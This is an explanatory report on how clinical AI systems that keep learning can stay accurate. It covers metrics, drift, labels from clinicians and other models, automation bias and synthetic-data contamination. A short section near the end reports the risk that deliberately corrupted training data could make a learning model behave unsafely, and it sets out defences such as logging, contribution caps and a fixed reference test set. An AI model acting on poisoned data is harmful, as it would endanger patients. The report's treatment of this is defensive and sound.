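# Keeping clinical AI accurate while it learns from people and other systems

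## What reliability means for a clinical system that keeps learning

Clinical AI is software that applies patterns from past patients' records to the care of new patients. A hospital might use it to estimate which inpatients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or to pick out a suspicious area on a scan. Developers train the model on cases where they already know the answer, measure how often it is right, and release it. Most models don't change after release, but some keep learning from clinicians' corrections, earlier patients' outcomes, or other hospitals and models. For those, the accuracy measured before release may not reflect the accuracy of the current version.

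The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) says in its *Trustworthy AI (TAI) Playbook* (2021), a guide for the department's own leaders, that AI systems should be able to "learn from humans and other systems" and should "produce accurate and reliable outputs consistent with the original design". These requirements fall under "Robust / Reliable", one of six principles that HHS credits to a framework by the consultancy Deloitte. They are not binding, since HHS describes the playbook as neither a formal policy nor a standard. It is hard for a system to meet all of them at once, because it must keep learning while staying accurate and consistent with its original design.

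*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that a model that keeps learning may diverge from the version the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed. Freezing the model avoids this, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* describes how changes in patients, clinical practice and measuring equipment gradually erode a static model's accuracy. Learning doesn't guarantee accuracy either. A model that trains on wrong diagnoses will reproduce them, and if its alerts have changed how doctors treat patients and keep records, it may train on records it helped to distort, creating a feedback loop.

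How badly the demands conflict depends on what "original design" means, and HHS left the phrase undefined in the playbook's public summary. If it means the model's exact internal numbers, any learning is a breach. If it means the model's purpose, its intended patients and the accuracy its makers promised, the model may change as long as those hold. At least one authorised device, Fibresolve, already works on the second reading. The software helps to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that its makers retrained it under a plan they had agreed with the FDA in advance, and that the new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original.

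### Locked and adaptive systems

Regulators call a model "locked" when it does not change in use. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reproduces the FDA's 2019 definition, under which a locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input. China's regulator, the NMPA, applies the same test, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. The makers of a locked model can still issue a new version, but the model doesn't change between versions.

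Batch updating is similar to locking. The developer collects new cases over some months, retrains the model, tests it and releases it, and the model then stays locked until the next release. Fibresolve works this way. A continuously learning system changes a little with each new case, or each day's cases, so the model used for Tuesday's patients may differ from Monday's, and nobody has had time to test it in between.

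Both systems learn from new data after release, which makes them adaptive in the broad sense used in *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* (2026) defines "learning medical AI" more narrowly, as software whose behaviour changes after release through planned updates, recalibration or drift. It neither assumes nor advocates real-time learning at the bedside. One practical obstacle to real-time learning is that the system needs a label to learn from, meaning the recorded answer, such as "had sepsis". In many areas of medicine, the definitive label comes well after the prediction.

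*AEGIS*, a study of how to govern model updates (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), states that AI devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation and that any later change needs controlled validation. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, agrees. Neither gives a percentage, and the nearest figure covers only change-control plans, the kind of advance agreement that Fibresolve used. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The makers of the other 751 could still update their products by applying to the FDA again, so the share of devices that ever receive a retrained version could be higher than 5.4%.

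Regulation is much of the reason many clinical AI systems don't keep learning once they are in use. China does not allow adaptive learning while a device is in use, and Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked versions, as *A decade of review in global regulation and research* notes. In the European Union, an update can trigger a fresh assessment, and the cost often leads manufacturers to sell a static model.

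Much less is known about clinical AI outside the regulators' lists. A federal survey by ONC, the US government's health-IT office, found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic record systems in 2024. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that 80% of hospitals used models from their record vendor, 52% used third-party models and 50% used models they had built themselves. A hospital can often retrain its own model without asking a regulator, but the survey figures cover use and checking, not how often hospitals retrain. *From Algorithm to Bedside* asserts that most deployed clinical AI tools never undergo systematic re-evaluation, and a team that never re-scores a model has little reason to update it. In the ONC survey, 79% of hospitals said they monitor models after launch, but both claims can be true because a hospital that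 monitors one model in ten still counts towards the 79%. ONC found that fewer hospitals checked all or most of their models.

### What changes when a system learns

"The model has changed" can mean several things, and some of them involve no training at all.

| What changes | What the change involves | In a sepsis system |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retraining re-estimates the numbers that turn a patient's data into a score | A raised lactate level adds more to the score than before |
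| Calibration | A correction rescales the finished score | A score of 20% becomes 10% |
| Threshold | Staff move the score at which an alert fires | Alerts start at 10% risk instead of 15% |
| Prompt | Someone edits the standing written instructions to a language model | The summary must now mention recent surgery |
| Retrieved documents | The texts that the software looks up before answering change | The hospital replaces its sepsis protocol |
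| Stored memory | The system keeps notes from earlier sessions and reads them again | Last week's correction by a nurse alters today's answer |

The first three rows apply to the ordinary prediction models that hospitals have used for years. Statisticians have standard names for how much such a model is changed, which *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* sets out. *Recalibration* adjusts only the overall level or spread of the predicted risks, *revision* re-estimates how much each predictor counts, and *extension* adds new predictors. Hospitals that adopt a model from elsewhere may do any of these. *Opportunities and Challenges in Using National EHR Networks for AI* describes sites adjusting thresholds, retraining on local data or adding their own variables.

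The last three rows cover generative AI, which produces text or images in response to open-ended requests. The FDA addressed such systems in an August 2026 discussion paper. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists changes to models, prompts, retrieval strategies and guardrails (the filters that block unwanted outputs) among the ways such a device evolves. It also covers updates by the outside company that supplies the underlying model, which can change the product without any action by the hospital or the device's manufacturer.

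*Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* objects that the distinction between locked and adaptive does not fit systems that draw on outside knowledge as it changes. If a hospital replaces the protocol that a language model consults, the same question can get a different answer even though nobody has altered the model's weights. Generative models can also word an answer differently each time, so a system in which nothing has changed could fail the FDA's 2019 test for a locked system. For these products, it is more useful to know which parts are fixed and who can alter the others than to have one label for the whole.

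Most of this is happening outside authorised devices. The trade outlet MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told the outlet that most generative tools now on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example in administrative work.

### Measuring accuracy on 1,000 patients

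Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis model on 1,000 inpatients, 100 of whom have sepsis. The model flags 200 patients, and 80 of them have sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 780 of 900, or 87%. The *false positive rate* is the share of patients without the condition whom it wrongly flags, here 120 of 900, or 13%. A nurse who answers the alerts will care more about the *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are correct. Here it is 80 of 200, or 40%, so three in five alerts are false.

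Most alerts can be wrong even at 87% specificity because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it nine to one. A modest error rate among the 900 without sepsis produces more alerts than a high success rate among the 100 with it. The share of correct alerts therefore depends on how common sepsis is. If only 50 of the 1,000 patients had it, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the model would flag 40 of them along with about 127 others, and the share of correct alerts would fall to 24%.

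Accuracy, the proportion of all patients the model classifies correctly, is a bad summary for the same reason. The model classifies 860 of the 1,000 patients correctly (80 with sepsis and 780 without), or 86%. A program that never flagged anyone would get 900 right, or 90%, and would miss every case of sepsis.

Afdideh and colleagues trained a sepsis classifier on public intensive-care data and tested it on 4,067 patients held out from training. Sensitivity was 72% and specificity 93%. On the ward of 1,000, it would find 72 of the 100 cases and raise about 60 false alarms, so roughly 55% of its alerts would be right. They built the model to test their software for governing updates and do not claim that it is suitable for clinical use. Whether it is better than the model in the example depends on whether 60 fewer false alarms are worth eight more missed cases. Some of the difference may come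 from where each team set the threshold. If the hospital lowered its own threshold so that its model flagged 300 patients, 90 of them with sepsis, sensitivity would rise to 90% and specificity would fall to 77% without any change to the weights.

Researchers therefore also want a measure that does not depend on the threshold. They usually use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or *AUROC*. It measures discrimination, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each patient with sepsis with each patient without it gives six pairs. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in all of them except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scoring would give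 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores leaves it at 0.83 but cuts a patient's predicted risk from 90% to 45%. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and how often the predicted event occurs. If a model gives 50 patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about 10 of them should have it. If only five do, the model is predicting twice the true risk for that group.

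Two numbers summarise calibration across all patients, both calculated on the odds scale. The *intercept*, ideally 0, measures whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall. In the group of 50, the predicted odds were 1 to 4 and the true odds were 1 to 9. If the model overestimated the odds by the same factor for all patients, the intercept would be about −0.8, the natural logarithm of the true odds divided by the predicted odds. The *slope*, ideally 1, measures whether the risks are too extreme. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, about 75% of patients given a 90% risk have the condition, as do about 25% of those given a 10% risk.

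Retraining can make a clinical model much less sensitive while barely changing its AUROC. In one test, Afdideh and colleagues deliberately retrained their classifier with a batch of 25,000 records that had corrupted labels and inputs. Sensitivity fell from 72% to 43%, but AUROC fell only from 0.92 to 0.91. The retrained model still ranked patients almost as well as before, but far fewer of the sick patients scored above the alert threshold. Monitoring AUROC alone would not have revealed that the model was missing more than half of the cases.

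### Reliability and robustness

A system is *reliable* if its outputs are as accurate as its makers claim, for the patients it is meant for, consistently over time and across versions. It is *robust* if it stays accurate when inputs, sites or conditions differ from those its makers built it on. HHS puts both words under one heading, but a model can have either quality without the other. The example model might hold its 80% sensitivity for three years in the hospital that trained it but drop to 60% in a hospital that orders blood tests later in the illness. It would then be reliable in the first hospital but not robust. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* uses "reliability" more narrowly, to mean calibration alone, and reports that it can deteriorate when a model moves to another site, which is a failure of robustness as defined here.

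Reliability also requires more than repeatability. A locked model that fails to detect sepsis in elderly patients will fail the same way every time, so it will pass the FDA's 2019 test despite being wrong.

A good average on one test doesn't establish reliability either. Because of chance, a measured sensitivity of 80% on only 100 septic patients, as in the example, is compatible with a true value from about 71% to 87%. An average can also hide a group for whom the model works badly. Say that 70 of the septic patients are on medical wards, where the model finds 64, and 30 are on surgical wards, where it finds 16. The total is still 80 of 100, but the model misses almost half of the septic patients on surgical wards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *Measure*, part of its guidance on managing AI risk, about classical measures that average across test cases.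 It recommends looking for groups of cases where the model fails and the consequences may be serious. Such gaps occur in practice. In Afdideh and colleagues' classifier, sensitivity differed by up to 12 percentage points between age groups or between the sexes, a disparity they considered small.

Updating a model can change which patients it misses, a problem that a locked model doesn't have. If the hospital retrains its model and the new version also finds 80 of the 100 cases, sensitivity is unchanged. But the 20 patients the new version misses may not be the same 20 the old one missed, and in the worst case the old version would have caught all of them. Doctors who had learned where they could rely on the old model would then rely on the new one in the wrong places. Consistency across versions therefore has to mean agreement on individual patients as well as matching totals.

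All of this works only if someone wrote down the claimed accuracy beforehand. Under HHS's checklist for the "Robust / Reliable" principle, teams choose performance measures and set thresholds before deployment, watch for drift in use, and retire the system when its performance shows that it no longer fits its purpose.

### Three kinds of drift

*Drift* is change over time in the patients, the data or the link between data and outcome, and it can lower a model's accuracy even if the model itself stays the same. Input drift, or covariate shift, is a change in the patients or measurements that reach the model, as when a hospital opens a geriatric ward or buys a new laboratory analyser. Prevalence drift is a change in how common the outcome is, as when sepsis falls from 100 patients in 1,000 to 50. Concept drift is a change in the link between inputs and outcome, so that the same pulse, temperature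 and blood results now indicate a different risk of sepsis.

NIST describes drift as the point at which a system no longer meets "the assumptions and limitations of the original design". Read alongside HHS's wording, this means a locked model can depart from its original design without changing, because the design included assumptions about the patients. Retraining may bring such a model back in line with its design.

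Hospitals can detect some kinds of drift sooner than others. Input drift shows up in patient data as they arrive, before diagnoses are known. Afdideh and colleagues' drift score compares 34 features of incoming patients with those of a reference group. It detects only input drift, and the researchers leave concept drift to future work. To detect concept drift directly, a hospital has to compare predictions with confirmed diagnoses, which arrive late.

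## Choosing what the system may learn from

The confirmed diagnoses that reveal concept drift are also the best source for a model to learn from. But they arrive late and take a lot of expert time, so teams often update models using sources that are already available, such as doctors' edits, responses to alerts, discharge records, another hospital's model, or notes drafted by a language model. Each source can mislead a model in a different way, so each needs different checks.

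### Experts' labels

The most direct source of labels is an expert who reads a patient's record and decides whether the patient had sepsis. Experts can weigh the evidence when no single test is conclusive and label cases that the hospital never coded properly, but they disagree with one another.

Suppose two doctors each review the 1,000 patients and each labels 100 as septic, but only 70 patients are on both lists. They agree on those 70 and on the 870 whom neither labelled septic, or 94% of the patients. Most of that agreement is on patients who plainly did not have sepsis. If each doctor had picked 100 patients at random, they would still have agreed on about 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, here (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67.

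A model that reproduced the first doctor's labels perfectly would have a sensitivity of only 70% when scored against the second doctor's. Training on one doctor's labels therefore teaches the model that doctor's habits as well as medicine. It's better to have a third expert settle the 60 disputed cases, and to keep the original labels, because disputed patients often have early or mild illness, when an alert could help most.

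The main resource needed for expert labels is clinicians' time. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes the testing of Hyperscribe, which turns recordings of consultations into chart entries. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians independently read the transcript and the patient's history, picked the best and worst of three to five drafts, and wrote criteria for a correct note. They took a median of 18 minutes per case, and the project used 919 hours of 20 clinicians' time. One clinician felt that some choices came down to finding "a distinction without a difference". Reviewers who must choose produce a label even when they have no preference, so a labelling form should let them answer "can't tell".

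### Edits and responses to alerts

Clinicians also produce labels during ordinary work. When a doctor edits a draft note, the edit shows what the doctor wanted, with almost no extra work. But some edits correct facts and others reflect taste. Clinicians sent 107 comments about Hyperscribe over three months. Some reported errors, such as a note that attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient. Another 18 complained that the notes were nearly verbatim or too compressed, and the right level of detail depends on the specialty, the type of note and the doctor. If a system learned from both kinds of comment in the same way, it would impose some doctors' style on everyone. The Hyperscribe team instead let users set their own preferences for structure.

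Error reports fell from 79% of comments in the first month to 30% in the last. These figures cover only comments clinicians chose to send, so they don't give an error rate. On the team's test cases, changes to prompts and data formats left the median score at about 84%. The median rose to about 95% when the team moved to newer underlying models.

An unedited draft is weaker evidence than an edited one, because the doctor may have checked every line and agreed, or may have signed the note without reading it.

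Responses to alerts have similar problems. On the ward of 1,000, staff accept or dismiss each of the model's 200 alerts. A nurse may dismiss an alert because the patient doesn't have sepsis, because a doctor started antibiotics an hour ago, or because three other patients need attention, and the log entry will be "dismissed" each time. Even if every response were a careful judgement about sepsis, the responses would identify the 120 false alarms but not the 20 missed cases, because staff can respond only to alerts that fired. A model that learned only from these responses would tend to alert less often and could miss more cases.

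A hospital can fix part of this by asking for a reason with each dismissal and using the dismissal as a label only when the reason is "not septic." For the rest, someone has to review a sample of patients the model did not flag.

### Recorded outcomes

Outcomes such as a positive blood culture, an admission to intensive care or a death depend less on anyone's opinion of the model. But many outcomes are known only for patients who had a test. Statisticians call the resulting error *verification bias*.

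Suppose doctors order the confirming tests only for the 400 of the 1,000 patients they suspect have sepsis, and find 80 of the 100 cases. The other 20 are among the 600 untested patients, whom the records list as not having sepsis. The model flagged 72 of the 80 confirmed cases and 8 of the 20 unconfirmed ones. Scored against the records, its sensitivity is 72 of 80, or 90%, although the true figure is 80%. The 8 correct alerts for unconfirmed cases also count as false alarms. Retraining on these records would teach the model that patients like those 20, whom doctors already tend to overlook, don't have sepsis.

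To check for missed cases, the hospital can have experts review the charts of a random sample of untested patients. If they review 150 of the 600, they should find about five cases. Each sampled patient represents four, so the estimate is 20 missed cases. This estimate is rough because it is based on so few cases, and a chart review can't recover a measurement that nobody took, but it does show whether the problem is large. A model's own alerts can also change which outcomes occur, and that problem calls for different remedies.

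### When a correction becomes an echo

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. It matters for learning because a correction is useful only if the person making it can disagree with the machine. If a doctor adopts the model's wrong answer and the hospital records it as the doctor's own, the model will train on its own mistake.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. It enrolled 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations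 for three of the six cases. Three reviewers, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored the diagnostic reasoning.

Physicians with unaltered AI advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none. Some of the gap may exist because good advice improved the other group's scores.

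In a later study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians from 21 countries answer 16 dermatology questions each. To separate the physicians' own judgment from the AI's influence, the study had them record their own answer before they saw the AI's answer with its cited sources. They could then change their minds. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians replaced a wrong answer with a right one in 110 of the 736 decisions, and a right answer with a wrong one in 23.

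When the AI was wrong and the physician had started out right, the physician abandoned the correct answer in 17 of 48 cases. This happened in 2 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the AI, and in 15 of the 23 where one did. These groups are small, and the physicians judged for themselves whether a citation supported the AI, so those already leaning towards its answer may have been more likely to see support.

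If a developer used these physicians' final answers, given with AI help, as labels, 128 of the 736 would be wrong, compared with 215 if the developer used their unaided answers. That improvement is an argument for using the AI-assisted answers. But some of the remaining errors would be copied from the AI, and a model trained on them would have no way to unlearn them.

The more doctors defer to a model when they label its cases, the more accurate it appears. Suppose that doctors on the ward of 1,000 review every one of the model's outputs with the output on the screen, and accept a quarter of the wrong ones. They confirm 30 of the 120 false alarms as sepsis and overlook 5 of the 20 missed cases. The records then list 125 patients with sepsis: the 80 that the model found, the 30 false alarms, and the 15 missed cases that the doctors caught. Measured against these labels, the model has a sensitivity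 of 110 out of 125, or 88%, and 55% of its alerts look correct, but the true figures are still 80% and 40%.

How much clinicians defer to AI varies widely between studies. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, found a much smaller effect. Accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was wrong, and by 9.6 points among students.

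At the other extreme, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists worked with a real system. The system's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 readings a pathologist adopted its error and became less accurate. A hospital has to measure its own deference rate because it can't rely on the rate from any of these settings.

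One remedy is to warn the clinician. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this in a trial with 72 physicians. The treatment group saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. Half of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Such warnings may improve care, but the clinician's label is still not independent, because three more models have influenced it.

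Learning is safer if the hospital records the clinician's opinion before the AI's output appears, as in Chanda and colleagues' study. The hospital can then store both this opinion and the clinician's answer after seeing the output, using the first as the label and the second for care. A sepsis alert can't wait for this step, so clinicians would instead give their opinions on a sample of old charts with the model's output removed.

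### Loss of skill

Recording the first opinion helps only if clinicians can still form a good one without the machine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether that ability declines after doctors start using AI. Doctors use colonoscopy to find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected polyps on the screen. They then used it on some days and not on others, as part of a randomised trial.

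The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors got used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

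If doctors miss an adenoma, a model that learns from these records may learn to treat that bowel as normal. The study was observational, so it can't establish that the software caused the decline. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that it did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which could affect detection considerably, and that it isn't clear whether all the later patients had been assigned to the no-AI group at random. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers still found lower odds of detection following exposure to AI (odds ratio 0.69). The numbers of advanced adenomas and cancers hardly changed.

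*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the studies of clinicians' skill inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss. The software does raise detection while it is on. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which clinicians found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with it and 36.7% without it. A hospital that depends on its clinicians' corrections should therefore keep some sessions without AI and track performance in them, with enough cases to detect a fall of a few percentage points.

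### Learning across hospitals

A model trained in one hospital learns only from that hospital's patients. Hospitals can use *federated learning* to train a model on patients from all of them without sending each other records. A coordinator sends every hospital the same starting model. Each hospital trains it on its own patients and returns only the adjusted weights. The coordinator averages these weights, usually in proportion to each hospital's number of patients, and sends the result back for another round.

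Suppose a hospital with 1,000 patients calculates a weight of 0.8 for raised lactate, and a hospital with 9,000 calculates 0.4. Averaged by number of patients, the shared weight is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.44, close to the larger hospital's figure. That may suit both hospitals, unless the larger one records sepsis only when a patient reaches intensive care. Its weight then describes a later stage of the illness, and the coordinator won't see this because the records never leave the hospital. Keeping the records local reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it, since weights can reveal something about the patients.

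The hospitals should therefore agree on a written definition of sepsis before they start, and have staff at each site label the same set of anonymised cases to check that they apply it the same way. Afterwards, each hospital needs to compare the shared model with its own on local patients. If its own model found 80 of 100 cases and the shared one finds 74, the hospital has a good reason to decline the update, regardless of the shared model's average across hospitals.

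### Labels from another model

A large language model can label thousands of old charts in the time an expert takes to read a few. A model can also cost far less than an expert. In a study by Shah and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model wrote scoring criteria for all 823 cases for about $14, or 2 cents per case, while each set that a clinician wrote cost about $29.50.

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, to pass on the teacher's abilities. The student often learns from the teacher's scores, such as a 70% risk of sepsis, because they carry more information than a yes or no. The teacher may also write the training examples. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, describe distillation through such synthetic data as a common way for knowledge to pass between families of models. They also describe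 a related technique in which a model generates stand-ins for its old training data, so that nobody has to store the originals. This could appeal to a hospital with strict privacy rules, but they warn that the stand-ins can drift in quality and may contain invented content.

A student model also inherits its teacher's blind spots. The example model found only 16 of the 30 septic patients on surgical wards. If the hospital used it to label old charts, the other 14 would go into the training set as patients without sepsis, and a student that reproduced every label would miss the same 14. Because agreement with the teacher doesn't measure accuracy, the team has to score the student on confirmed diagnoses, ward by ward, and check whether the two models fail on the same patients. Adding a second teacher helps if it makes different mistakes, but models trained on much the same text may agree on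 a wrong answer.

### Machine-written notes in the record

A team may train on machine-written text without meaning to. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, cite a figure of 31.5% for the share of US hospitals that had already deployed generative AI in clinical work. They give the example of a patient with a small pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, whose AI-drafted reports repeatedly state "no acute findings". The reports stay in the record, and a later model trained on them will learn that such scans are normal.

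People can't reliably pick out the machine-written material afterwards. In Shah and colleagues' project, clinicians judged whether each case came from a real consultation or a model. They recognised 86.4% of the invented cases but only 63.5% of the real ones. A hospital that used such judgements to clean its data would throw away more than a third of its real cases.

He and colleagues tested what happens when each generation of a model learns from the previous generation's output. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 216,307 real radiology reports and had it write a synthetic set. For each later generation, up to the fourth, they started again from the original GPT-2 and trained it only on the previous generation's synthetic reports. Vocabulary fell from 12,078 different words to about 200. In the sample they analysed, the fourth generation's reports never mentioned a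 mass, a nodule or a fracture.

The same thing happened when the model had real images to work from. The researchers trained a different system on 9,781 chest X-rays, and each generation learned from reports written by the previous one. The share of reports that declared no acute findings despite confirmed disease rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Vocabulary size alone would be a poor warning sign, because in a larger model trained on notes about glaucoma patients, the number of different words more than tripled while the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma fell by 78.5%.

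The researchers then mixed real reports back in, using 5,000 reports per generation. They measured *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next word of a text, on real clinical notes. After four generations without real data, perplexity had risen from about 5 to 212.

| Real reports in each generation | Perplexity on real notes, fourth generation |
|---|---|
| None | 212 |
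| 25% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 6.8 |
| 75% | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement in perplexity came from the first 25% of real data. At that share, though, the vocabulary of the model's output still shrank to 43 different words, or 93 when the researchers also filtered the synthetic reports for quality. They conclude that real data may need to make up 50% to 75% of the mix, and that the best share probably varies with the task. Adding more synthetic text did not help, and perplexity reached 347 when they let the synthetic set grow to 25,000 reports.

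No hospital's records are purely synthetic, because new patients arrive every day, laboratories measure their blood, and doctors write some notes themselves and correct others. He and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled a controlled, accelerated loop and that real contamination may be more gradual. When they mixed real text into the training data, even a modest share prevented most of the loss in predicting real notes. The experiment is therefore best read as a warning about how records may change, not how quickly. Rare findings disappeared early, so a team can count how often pneumothorax, fractures and other uncommon findings appear in each new batch of notes and compare this with the years before the hospital adopted drafting software.

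He and colleagues also argue that informal human review won't stop the decline, because later generations remain fluent and confident, but their own test doesn't show this. Two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries and rewrote 56.8% of the text in the first generation and 87.6% in the third and fourth, so reviewers who took their time did notice the decline. Research on automation bias gives reason to doubt that a tired doctor at the end of a shift would do the same. He and colleagues recommend that hospitals permanently tag AI-generated text in the record and require a minimum share of verified human-written data in any retraining.

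### Feedback kept in memory

A language-model system with stored memory can learn from feedback without changing its weights. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) compared two grades of feedback for this kind of learning. Their tasks were in banking rather than clinical care. An AI agent dealt with simulated customers and had to find the right rule among about 700 policy documents. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory software they tested.

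The agent, running on Mistral Large, attempted each of 97 tasks four times. In the baseline condition, it could search the policies but kept nothing between attempts. In the second, it was told after each attempt only whether it had succeeded. In the third, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The software then stored a rule of the form "when this happens, do that".

| Condition | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Chance of repeating a success at the next attempt |
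|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 13 of 97 | not reported |
| One-bit verdict | 10.3% | 16 of 97 | 0.88 |
| Full correction | 17.0% | 32 of 97 | 0.65 |

The agent learned more from corrections than from verdicts, but it retained its successes less well. This may be partly because corrections let it solve harder tasks than it could have solved alone, whereas with verdicts it could retain only solutions it had found itself. On a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

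In this experiment, the feedback was always correct and came immediately after each task, whereas clinical feedback is often late, missing or wrong. The same tasks came back four times, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would handle a new kind of problem. Tablan and colleagues also observe that a rule general enough to be useful can be wrongly applied to a situation that only looks similar. On a surgical ward, a rule such as "do not flag fever on the day after an operation" would spare staff many false alarms but also silence the alert for a patient whose infection started early.

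Two features of their design would be worth keeping in a hospital. The software stored lessons only after a task had ended, which kept confident mid-conversation mistakes out of the store. When the only feedback was that a task had failed, the agent could record what to avoid but could not assert what would have been right. Stored lessons also have an advantage over model weights because a person can read them and delete a bad one. But one wrong lesson in a shared store can affect every later patient with a similar case, so each entry needs an author, a date, a link to the case it came from and an expiry date.

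### Deliberate corruption

Most bad training data is accidental, but some may be deliberate. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that a model that keeps learning can start behaving unsafely if someone feeds it corrupted data on purpose, or if it accidentally loses its safety training as it learns other things. A clinical system that accepts feedback from many people is exposed to both risks.

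The defences against malicious data and faulty exports are much the same. The hospital limits who can submit training data, logs each submission, caps the share that any one person or site can contribute, and keeps new data separate until someone has examined it. It also scores the model before and after training on each batch, using a fixed reference set of test cases that it never uses for training. This comparison would have made the damage from Afdideh and colleagues' corrupted batch obvious.

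### An intake procedure

The checks above work best as one routine that every batch goes through before training. The routine starts with provenance, or where each entry came from. Staff can't reconstruct this later, so the software has to record it when the entry is made.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Who set the label | Ward doctor, at discharge |
| Evidence for the label | Positive blood culture |
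| What that person had seen | The model's alert, before deciding |
| Who wrote the notes | Language model draft, signed without edits |
| Model version in use | Version 3 |
| Site and date | Surgical ward, 4 March |

The next step is to mark the entries that a machine influenced, such as notes that a model drafted and diagnoses that followed an alert. Labels for patients who were never flagged also count, because doctors who know that the ward has a sepsis model may be reassured when it raises no alert. An entry is independent only if the clinician recorded an opinion before seeing the output, or worked where no output was available. Marked entries can still go into training, but the team should know what share of the data they make up and, following He and colleagues, set a minimum for independent entries.

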